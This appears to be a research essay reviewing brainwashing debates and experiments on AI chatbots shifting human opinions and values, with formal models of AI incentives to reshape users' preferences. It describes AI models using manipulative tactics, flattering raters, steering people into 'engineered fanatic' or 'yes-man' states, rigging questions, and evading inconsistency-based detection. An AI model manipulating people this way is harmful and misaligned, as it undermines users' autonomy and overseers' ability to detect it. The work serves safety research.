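Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University, tried to defend a concept of brainwashing that doesn't depend on claims about free will. In Zablocki (2005), he agrees with critics that claims about the loss of free will are unscientific because they can't be shown to be false. His theory is about what happens after people join, when a powerful but otherwise ordinary process of social influence deepens a convert's commitment until leaving becomes very difficult. *Exit Cost Analysis* presents brainwashing in this sense as only one of several things that can make it harder to leave a religious community.

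The 900 guests in Barker's study who never joined don't count against this version, because it isn't about recruitment. The 60 or so who joined and soon left are more of a problem, though Zablocki could reply that the process had not yet worked on them, or that the church didn't use it on everyone.

The psychologist Dick Anthony attacked Zablocki's theory in a 103-page critique. He argued that every theory of brainwashing depends on a distinction between voluntary and involuntary conduct, and that Zablocki had introduced this distinction covertly. Zablocki responded by dividing the critique into 98 propositions and judging each one. He concluded that none was simultaneously an objection, relevant to his theory, and correct. He was not a neutral judge, and he was defending only the claim that one could test for brainwashing, not any claim about how often it happens.

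Zablocki quotes Anthony's objection that the theory offers no testable criterion for the costs of leaving that brainwashing is supposed to create, but gives it too little weight. If a member wants to leave but can't bring herself to do it, her wishes conflict with her behavior, and an interviewer who gained her trust could discover this. If she no longer wants to leave, there is no conflict to find, and the high cost of leaving looks the same as devotion. A happily married woman would also find it very painful to leave her husband. So the inner costs are easiest to recognize when the influence has been incomplete. Outer costs, such as losing a home, savings or contact with one's children, are easier to measure, but they don't show what the person would want without them.

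*Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* reviews this exchange and a similar one between the sociologists Stephen Kent and Lorne Dawson. It finds that the participants were imprecise about whether "brainwashing" meant a psychological condition or a social program, and disagreed about what it implied for people's ability to act freely. The imprecision matters because an inconsistency test examines only the member. Something about the member should reveal a psychological condition, but investigators can look for a social program in what the group does, however consistent its members are.

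### Deception, leaving and later testimony

Both sides therefore also relied on other evidence, including evidence of deception. Unification Church members told the psychiatrist Marc Galanter that in the early 1970s about half of new American recruits had come in through deceptive means, and in the San Francisco area recruiters generally hid what they were doing. This is good evidence of wrongdoing, regardless of how coherent the recruits later became. It is weaker evidence about why they stayed, because someone can accept a deceptive dinner invitation, learn who the hosts are, and still come to believe them.

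Rates of leaving favored the skeptics. Besides the high turnover among British recruits, Barker reports that a large majority of the first cohort of children who grew up in the movement have left it. Their parents and teachers had years to shape them and no earlier adult values to overcome. If any group could have permanently instilled its values, one would expect it to have done so with these children. But we can infer little about the people who remained from those who left.

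Former members' testimony was the main evidence for control, and it had several biases. Barker noted in 1986 that supporters of the brainwashing model had rarely studied current members. They relied on people who had left, especially those who had been through "deprogramming", in which hired deprogrammers kidnapped members and held them until they renounced their faith. Several studies found that people who had left on their own were considerably less critical of the movements than those who had been deprogrammed. This may be partly because parents were more likely to hire deprogrammers when a group seemed dangerous. People's stories of joining and leaving also grow more selective with time. Lifton saw this in the released prisoners he studied, whose accounts had changed by the time he visited them again.

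Deprogramming could in principle have tested whether members still held their old values. If a few days away from the group restored those values, this would suggest that the person had never lost them. But a deprogrammer who locks someone up until she changes her mind is using the prison's basic method, so her new opinions may be compliance too. Her account of having been a victim could be coherent and sincere even if it came partly from the deprogrammer. According to Barker, deprogramming also often failed, and many members returned to their movement more fanatical and no longer trusting their parents. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member of FAIR, a British group that campaigned against cults, of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist.

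In the preface to the 1989 edition of his book, Lifton writes that deprogrammers were using his chapter on totalitarian thinking, and that he had heard of cult leaders studying it too, supposedly to show that their groups were different.

The scholars on both sides had interests in the dispute. Singer and Ofshe served as expert witnesses, and in 1992 they unsuccessfully sued the American Psychological Association over its treatment of their work. Barker began her research after the Unification Church invited her to a conference, and she defended scholars who attended such events, although she used independent funding for the study. Opponents called her a cult apologist. None of this refutes anyone's data, but the counts of who joined and who left are easier to trust than either side's interpretation of what members said.

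### Can people create new values in others at will?

There is little evidence that anyone has had a reliable method of brainwashing. The Chinese Communists controlled their prisoners' food, sleep, company and hope of release for years, but most of the Western prisoners went home hostile to Communism. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the CIA looked for a technique of its own, experimenting with methods from electroshock to LSD, and found nothing that worked dependably. About one in 25 guests at the Unification Church's workshops stayed in the church.

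However, Father Simon, a few of Schein's Americans and some long-term members of new religions did change in lasting and largely coherent ways. But nobody could choose in advance who would change and how. Simon's colleagues described him as a man of strong but changeable enthusiasms. He had once come back from three years in the United States convinced that American life was superior. He had also longed for years to be closer to the Chinese, and his captors gave him that. The Americans who changed most came home with more sympathy for the poor and for the Chinese people, rather than the obedience to the Party that thought reform was meant to produce. Schein and colleagues thought their politics were no further left than those of many people who had never been imprisoned in China.

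A movement that can keep recruiting may be satisfied with 40 converts out of 1,000, whoever they are, but the teacher's acquaintance has to make her in particular want one specific thing. Judging by this record, he would probably fail unless she was already lonely, grateful to him or angry with her daughter.

The record may also undercount cases where manipulation succeeded. People come to the attention of researchers and courts when they leave, complain or have relatives who complain. Nobody has a reason to investigate a person whose new values fit together and whose family accepts those values. Lifton almost missed his best example, Father Simon. He had heard in Hong Kong that Simon didn't want to see him, and they met years later only because another priest introduced them.

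## Can AI conversations shift values, and do the shifts hold together?

Experiments with AI chatbots can detect even a coherent change in preferences, because researchers can ask people what they want before the conversation. A chatbot then pushes them in a chosen direction, and the researchers compare them with people who talked to a chatbot about something else. Researchers who study cults usually lack this baseline and have to work out afterward what a convert used to want. Most of the chatbot experiments measured how far a conversation moved people's answers, and only a few checked whether the new answers fit with the person's other views.

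Not all of this influence is manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its aim and offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation deliberately bypasses their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Someone could reach the same opinion either way and hold it just as consistently.

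### Moral judgments after five minutes

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. For each scene, they rated how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. The chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's judgment for four scenes, and chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the scenes once more.

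The chatbot argued for a stricter judgment if the person had rated the act below 5 on the nine-point scale, and for a more lenient one if the rating was above 5. The same person could therefore go through all three conditions. The table gives average immorality ratings for those who returned.

| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
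| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, and the shift was still present two weeks later. Further movement by then was too small to be statistically reliable, so the results support a lasting effect better than the growing one that Teng and colleagues suggest.

The lasting effect is less certain than it looks. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the neutral-chat scenes that people had rated high from those they had rated low. These ratings hardly moved during the five minutes, so the immediate effect seems real. But over the next two weeks the high ratings fell even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues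 analyzed the change during the chat and the change over the following two weeks separately. They did not compare the total change, from before the chat to two weeks later, with the total change in similar neutral-chat scenes, which would have shown how much of it was drift.

The chatbot's methods fall somewhere between rational persuasion and manipulation. Its instructions were to raise relevant considerations, such as foreseeable harm or the pressure the wrongdoer was under. They also gave it a "neutral position" and barred it from ever revealing which way it was pushing. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the attempt, but they inferred this from participants finding both chatbots equally likable and convincing. They did not ask participants whether the chatbot seemed to have a motive, and a person can suspect one and still enjoy the conversation.

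### How quickly do the changes fade?

A much larger study with a longer follow-up found that most of the effect disappeared. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change strangers' opinions on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers. After about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the same AI, the debaters reached 9.7 points.

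Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants answered the same questions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up, but they found no sign that uneven dropout explained the AI's remaining advantage. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did. When both groups received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

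The simplest explanation for the contrast with Hong Kong is time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which also tested political opinions in Britain, reports that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of an AI conversation remained after one month. The three studies therefore found no measurable loss at two weeks, a loss of more than half at one month, and a loss of about six sevenths at five to ten months. If people lost the same share every month, an effect that had shrunk to 40 percent after one month would be down to 1 percent after five, far less than the one seventh or so that remained. Most of the effect seems to fade early and a small part lasts, though the studies used different models and questions.

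The Hong Kong study may also have missed some fading, because the drift toward the middle would have moved ratings in the same direction as the chatbot did, hiding any loss. The studies also covered different topics. People hear about government policy from friends and the news, which can pull a changed opinion back, but they rarely discuss with friends whether an imaginary manager should have promoted his cousin. Teng and colleagues suggest instead that the effects of AI arguments last because the chatbot can tailor them precisely. The British follow-up only weakly supports this, since the AI's effects lasted somewhat better than the human persuaders' but still mostly disappeared.

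All these figures come from one or a few short conversations, but the retired teacher sees her acquaintance every week and could talk to a chatbot every day. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this repeated contact, with a dataset of 3,080 conversations from 770 Italian adults. Each person discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. After each session, they reported how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they still held their original view. They also divided a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a related charity. Researchers could use these answers to see whether changes in opinion accumulate and whether the hypothetical donations change along with them. But people's own reports of how much they have changed are unreliable, because people who change a belief tend to misremember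 what they used to think. The final dataset also includes only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered, and those who kept coming back may be unusual.

### Facts and tactics

The AI's advantage over human experts seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to about the length and speed of the debaters', it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved.

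The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. By the DeepMind definition, an honest AI that gives someone 37 true facts is persuading her rationally, and one that knowingly mixes in falsehoods is manipulating her, but she may not be able to tell whether she was persuaded or manipulated.

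*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of evidence more directly. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and had an AI argue against it. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 people rated their confidence that the theory was true, which averaged about 82 out of 100 before the conversation. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

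| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI tried to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI avoided evidence and reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence clearly differed from the standard one, with an effect about two thirds smaller. The other comparisons could have missed a difference of up to about 6 points, so being open about its aim may have made the AI somewhat less persuasive. In the second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues measured all these effects immediately afterward.

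On this evidence, an AI can change people's minds considerably without tricks, and giving up a false theory because of good counterarguments is a legitimate change. But the evidence also suggests an easy way to manipulate people into coherent preferences. Suppose a chatbot uses invented evidence to convince the teacher that her daughter plans to sell the house to a developer. The teacher still loves her daughter, takes promises seriously, and wants the house to stay a family home, but she now concludes that the acquaintance would look after it better. The chatbot has changed none of her values, so her new wish need not clash with any of them. An inconsistency test would find little wrong, because the error is in her beliefs about the world.

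Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulative tactics directly, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, or chose between two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third then read a set of one-sided cards. The rest talked to Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. In the other half, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

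An AI judge found at least one such tactic in 30.3 percent of the model's replies about public policy when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it did not. On policy, both versions of the model changed opinions more than the cards did, but the researchers detected no difference between the two versions. In the other two areas, the instructions to manipulate sometimes increased the model's influence, making people more likely to strengthen an existing preference for a fund and to reverse their preference between supplements.

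People were less likely to change their opinion in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it maligned some group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. None of the tactics predicted what people did afterward. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Still, Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses such tactics is a poor guide to how much it changes people's minds. An assistant that checked the acquaintance's messages for threats and guilt trips might therefore overlook the messages that changed the person's mind.

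An AI can also influence people without having a goal. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in Britain. Participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, except for a control group that only recorded their own views. When the model was instructed to maintain one of these positions, opinions moved toward it. Opinions also became more favorable to feminism when the model had no assigned position, presumably because of leanings it acquired in training. The model flattered or deferred to almost everyone, which affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved.

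In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, chatbots that argued from political values changed attitudes overall, but people with more extreme views sometimes seemed to become more entrenched. The apparent entrenchment was noticed by reading the conversations and is a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

### Do related values move too?

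The Hong Kong study provides some evidence on whether connected judgments change together. Participants rated both immorality and punishment, but the chatbot was instructed to change only the immorality ratings. Teng and colleagues conclude that its effect did not reliably extend to punishment. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people judged the act less wrong but did not want significantly less punishment for it. When it argued for strictness, the rise in punishment ratings was significant only after two weeks.

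The averages are less clear. Among the 26 people who went through all three conditions, punishment ratings always moved in the same direction as immorality ratings, but only 42 to 69 percent as far. The sample is too small to show whether punishment partly followed or did not follow at all. A gap between the two is also weak evidence of leftover conflict, because someone can decide that a teacher who hits a pupil's hand is slightly less immoral than they first thought and still want the same penalty.

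In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) looked at a much wider set of values. They gave 200 Americans three real dilemmas, one at a time, such as whether a man should take a better job in another city when his partner likes the city they live in. For each dilemma, people wrote advice and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions did not mention any values.

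The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged human values in a circle, with values that usually go together next to each other and values that usually compete on opposite sides. Self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power, is opposite self-transcendence, which includes concern for others, and openness to change is opposite conservation, which includes tradition and security. If a conversation raised only one of these four groups, the profile would look lopsided. If it raised one, lowered its opposite and left the two between them balanced, the whole profile would shift toward one side of the circle.

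After the conversations, people gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than people who had read the text did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Most of the difference came from self-enhancement. In each of the three chatbot groups, at least 99 percent of the average change was a rotation of the circle of values. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an AI conversation can move related values together.

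The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from that person's scores, to measure priorities rather than general enthusiasm. A rise in one value therefore automatically lowers the other adjusted scores, and people's unadjusted concern for others hardly fell. This arithmetic doesn't fully explain the result, since a rise in self-enhancement alone would have produced a figure of only about two thirds. But with only four adjusted scores, a change in a random direction would reach 99 percent about one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation because all three chatbot groups changed in nearly the same direction.

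The shift also did not last through the session, which took about half an hour. When people advised on the third dilemma, without AI, the difference from the reading group was close to zero. Rahman and colleagues think the conversations changed which values were on people's minds rather than the values they hold long term. Asking people again later, one of the simplest inconsistency tests, would have caught the change. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their values had moved, so those opinions would not have helped detect it.

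### Do actions follow?

An assistant can also compare what the teacher says with what she does. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both stated support and action in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. Those who discussed the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who chatted about a neutral topic in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They also became more supportive of the petition.

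The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Leading people through increasingly specific commitments, similar to the foot-in-the-door technique, raised it by 20.6 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

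So influence can make what a person says differ from what she does. A chatbot might persuade the teacher to say that the acquaintance should have the house without getting her to call the lawyer, and an assistant that noticed this would have a reason to ask her about it. The correlations do not show how often this happens, because they compare groups of people who had different conversations. Within each group, the people whose attitudes changed most could still have been the most likely to sign. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict.

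Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. A tester would see a new gap between words and deeds in someone who came to support the petition but didn't sign it. If someone who already supported it was influenced to sign, she would look more consistent than before. Likewise, if the teacher had already been half inclined to leave the acquaintance something, a chatbot that got her to act on it would make her look more consistent.

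The DeepMind study also asked people to sign petitions and give up money, but it always offered a petition that matched their final opinion. They could decline to act on that opinion but could not act against it.

### Would the new answers survive rewording?

No published experiment appears to have used an AI conversation to shift a person's values and then asked the same person about those values in several frames. The objection to inconsistency tests therefore lacks direct evidence, and nobody knows whether the shifts in these studies would disappear if the questions were framed differently. The table shows what each study measured.

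| Study | Several frames | Related values | Words and deeds | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | No | Punishment ratings | No | Two weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (expert persuaders) | No | No | Opinions and donations in separate experiments | About 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | No | Support for the organization behind the petition | Yes, but compared between groups | No |
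| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No | Only actions that matched the final opinion | No |
| Costello and colleagues | Two wordings, for different people | No | No | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | Four groups of values | No | The next task |
| Frantzi and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Carrillo and colleagues | No | No | Hypothetical donation | Weekly for four weeks |

Two studies partly address this question. In the conspiracy experiments, the statement that people rated normally included the evidence they had cited for their theory, so a lower rating might have meant that they had given up the evidence but still believed the theory. Costello and colleagues therefore had another group rate a more general statement. Belief fell by 13.3 points, about as much as with the usual wording, which suggests that belief in the theory itself had weakened. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief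 updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that wording a statement for or against a proposal changed people's initial opinions on two topics, but made no detectable difference to how far they later changed their minds. In both studies, as in the disease problem, each person saw only one wording, so neither study could detect whether the same person would answer the two wordings inconsistently.

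The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could have an AI argue for a "tax on large estates" with half of the participants and chat about cats with the rest. A week later, they would ask everyone about the tax under that name and, several questions apart, as a "death tax". Suppose the persuaded group's support is 13 points higher than the control group's under the first name. If it is also 13 points higher under the second, the change has carried over completely, and comparing answers under the two names will not reveal it. If it is only 3 points higher, the persuaded group's answers are further apart than they would otherwise have been, which the comparison could detect.

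The comparison with a control group matters because people's answers vary with the wording even without AI influence. Suppose average support would normally be 60 out of 100 for the "estate tax" and 40 for the same tax when it is called the "death tax". If an AI argued only about the "death tax", and its influence worked only under that name, it might raise support for the "death tax" to 53. This crude influence would shrink the gap from 20 points to 7, and a tester without a control group would conclude that these people had unusually consistent views.

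Researchers could add questions about related values and a chance to sign a petition, and they could compare an honest AI with a manipulative one. *DeliberationBench* (2026) already compares the opinion changes that AI conversations produce with those from organized public deliberation, which is one way to judge whether a shift looks healthy. Ethics would limit the manipulative version. Nobody could justify spending two years persuading a widow to give up her house, and Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements and small bonuses because they could not justify causing real harm.

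## Would a capable AI leave people with coherent preferences?

In most of the chatbot experiments, researchers told the AI which way to sway people. The teacher's AI assistant has no such instructions, so whether it would try to change her mind depends on what its training rewards. If those rewards led it to change her mind, they wouldn't necessarily make her new preferences coherent.

### Why changing a preference can pay

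Suppose the teacher wants her daughter to visit every week. Her AI assistant could try to persuade the daughter to come, or it could persuade the teacher that weekly visits are tiring and that she is happier without them. If the assistant's training rewards only the teacher's contentment, either outcome earns the same reward, and persuading the teacher may be easier.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. The paper's version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), adds cognitive states, written θ, which include anything in the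 person that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*_θ. The AI's actions can change the person as well as the world, so the model uses the probability *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.

In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. He is a conspiracy theorist at the next step if it does, and returns to his natural state if it does nothing.

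| Bob's state | Reward if the AI shows him conspiracy theories | Reward if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob's judgment at each step determines the reward for that step. Doing nothing earns 10 per step. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step, when he objects, and 100 at each later step, since he then approves for as long as the AI continues. Over *n* steps, doing nothing earns 10*n* and influencing him earns 100*n* − 200, so influencing him earns more from the third step on. After three steps the totals are 30 for doing nothing and 100 for influencing him, and after ten they are 100 and 800.

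Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that the AI can cause but not undo. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without the change, then every optimal plan over a long enough period includes it.

Bob the conspiracy theorist would pass an inconsistency test because he wants the AI to show him conspiracy theories every time, even if he stopped believing them. But the formal model behind this example can't show that a real AI would leave him this consistent, because it assigns him a complete reward function in every cognitive state. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's model of overridden preferences, it assumes that the changed person is coherent.

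Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples suggests how this could happen. In a cooking game, a player can carry onions or deliver finished dishes, and they come to enjoy whichever task they do more. Each onion they carry moves their preference half the remaining way toward onions, so three onions move it seven eighths of the way. Every dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy. A robot rewarded for the player's enjoyment would therefore gain by blocking the plates until the player gave up and carried onions. The player would then say they like carrying onions and choose to do it, so comparing what they say with what they do would reveal no inconsistency.

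### Eight ways to score a changing person

Designers could try to remove the incentive by choosing a different objective. Carroll and colleagues compared eight.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What the AI does to Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influences him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | Can reward changing people |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influences him | Ignores all earlier objections |
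| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The judgments the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must not alter how the person changes | Leaves him alone | Stops the AI from helping people improve their preferences |
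| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone if he is in his natural state | Ignores long-term harm |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Depends on which they choose | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All the person's possible selves, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Often allows only doing nothing |

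Carroll and colleagues show that an AI that cares only about someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that judges every outcome by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It would protect Bob in his natural state, but it would also lead a recommender to choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid this.

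Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. The four numbers in Bob's example also describe Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired but is glad of the nudges once she has energy. Many people would object to what the AI does to Bob but not to what it does to Diana, yet an objective that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike.

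These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues liken recommenders trained to maximize clicks to real-time reward, and the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Flattering the rater or hiding an inconvenient fact can therefore increase the model's reward. But a model has little chance to reshape anyone's values with a single answer, so we expect a stronger incentive to do so in systems trained on long relationships with users.

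### Fanatics and yes-men

Stuart Armstrong's *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015) lists stock objections to proposals for controlling AI, including that an AI can manipulate, hack or seduce people. His *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes a conflict in AI systems that learn their values over time. Such a system still acts on its current values, so it has a reason to manipulate the process that will give it new ones. In 2017, Armstrong considered what a manipulated person might be like.

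Suppose an AI earns points for achieving a goal only if a person agrees that it should pursue that goal. If it can influence what she agrees to, it does best by getting her to agree to whichever goal earns the most points. It might turn her into what Armstrong called an engineered fanatic, someone with fixed values that suit the AI. For example, the teacher might come to care only that her kitchen clock shows the right time. Her preferences would be coherent because she would rank every option by that one goal, and the assistant could satisfy her by replacing the clock's battery. Her sister would be horrified, but only because she remembers what the teacher used to care about.

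Alternatively, the AI might turn the person into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. If the teacher agreed as readily with everyone, she would tell her assistant that the acquaintance should have the house and tell her sister that it should go to her daughter. A test with two askers would expose the contradiction. But if she deferred only to the AI, her answers would be as consistent as its suggestions, whoever asked.

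Armstrong proposed a sign of manipulation that doesn't depend on the person's consistency. In an honest learning process, the values a person ends up with should not depend sensitively on the AI's initial aims. Suppose the assistant can earn 6 points if the teacher wants her daughter to have the house and 9 if she wants the acquaintance to have it. If it can't influence her, it serves whichever wish she has, and doubling the points for the daughter changes nothing. If it can influence her, it will steer her toward the acquaintance under the original scoring, but toward her daughter if the points for that wish are doubled to 12. Her final wish then depends on the AI's scoring, so it probably came from the AI.

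This check fails for yes-men, as Armstrong himself pointed out. An agreeable teacher is useful under either scoring, so the assistant would make her agreeable, and the kind of person she becomes would not depend on its aims. Her later answers might still depend on those aims, because she would follow whatever the assistant suggested. But to check this, someone would have to know what the same AI would have done with different aims, and they can't learn that from the teacher's answers alone.

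An AI could benefit from leaving people with either coherent or incoherent preferences. A yes-man, who adopts whatever goal the AI suggests, is more flexible because the AI can suggest a new goal when the old one becomes difficult. A fanatic, who sticks to one goal, needs less attention. An AI rewarded for satisfaction might favor coherence, because a diner whose preferences form a cycle will always wish for a different dish, and removing the cycle could make the diner more satisfied. A business that charges a fee for every swap would rather keep the cycle, since it earns money each time the diner changes dishes.

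### Explaining a contradiction away

An AI that learns from people's answers may also fail to recognize a contradiction that it caused. In 2016 Armstrong illustrated this with an AI that has to learn whether people value cake or death. They say "cake" when it asks a dull question and "death" when it asks a sufficiently seductive one. A human tester would easily recognize this as a framing effect.

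But if the AI assumes that people are rational, it can treat the wording of the question as part of what they value. It can then conclude that people prefer cake in a world where it asked the dull question and death in a world where it asked the seductive one. These preferences don't contradict each other, because they concern different worlds, and they predict every answer correctly. If death is easier to provide than cake, the AI can ask the seductive question and then act on the answer.

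Similarly, the assistant might find that the teacher names her daughter when asked who should inherit the house, but names the acquaintance when asked whether kindness deserves a reward. It could conclude that she wants different things depending on the question, and then choose which question to ask, rather than treat the inconsistency as a warning sign.

Designers can't avoid this by telling the AI to ignore its own questions, because a question, once asked, is part of the world like any other sound. Armstrong thought the AI had to know that people are irrational, recognize this as an example of that irrationality, and have sound principles for deciding how to ask. He also thought many designs might avoid the problem by learning such principles early enough.

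*Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* gives a rule against rigging the answers. If *p*(*u*) is the AI's confidence that *u* describes the right values, then the confidence it expects to have after any action *a* must equal its current confidence, so *E*[*p*(*u*) | *a*] = *p*(*u*). An AI that is 50 percent sure that cake is right may ask a question that will settle the matter if it thinks both answers are equally likely, but not if it already knows that the answer will be "death".

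In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the AI chooses whom to ask from 100 people called Harry, who all say "cake", and one Gertrude, who says "death". The AI starts out equally unsure about both, but death is easier to provide, so without the rule it would gain by asking Gertrude. In the teacher's case, this would be like asking about the house only when the acquaintance is in the room.

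### Selection without intent

Training against detected manipulation could also increase the share that is coherent, even if no AI aims for coherence. Suppose a company finds that its assistants have manipulated 1,000 people, 900 of them crudely and 100 coherently. It introduces an inconsistency test that detects 80 percent of crude manipulation and 5 percent of coherent manipulation, then retrains its assistants to eliminate whatever the test detects. If this works perfectly, 180 crude cases and 95 coherent ones remain, and the coherent share rises from 10 to about 35 percent. After a second round with the same detection rates, it is about 71 percent.

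The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, gives the same result. If *z* measures a trait and *w* measures how well each case survives selection, the trait's average changes by Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*, where *w̄* is the average survival. In the first round, the covariance is 0.0675 and average survival is 0.275, so the coherent share rises by 0.245, from 10 to about 35 percent. Here a well-meaning company does the selecting, whereas Dai worried about an adversary with greater optimization power.

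*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the mechanism in a simple simulation of reinforcement learning. The simulation rewarded actions only for their quality, but the actions also had a second trait that was correlated with quality. This trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the changes very well. The simulation did not involve human preferences, so it supports the general mechanism but not the figures in the company example.

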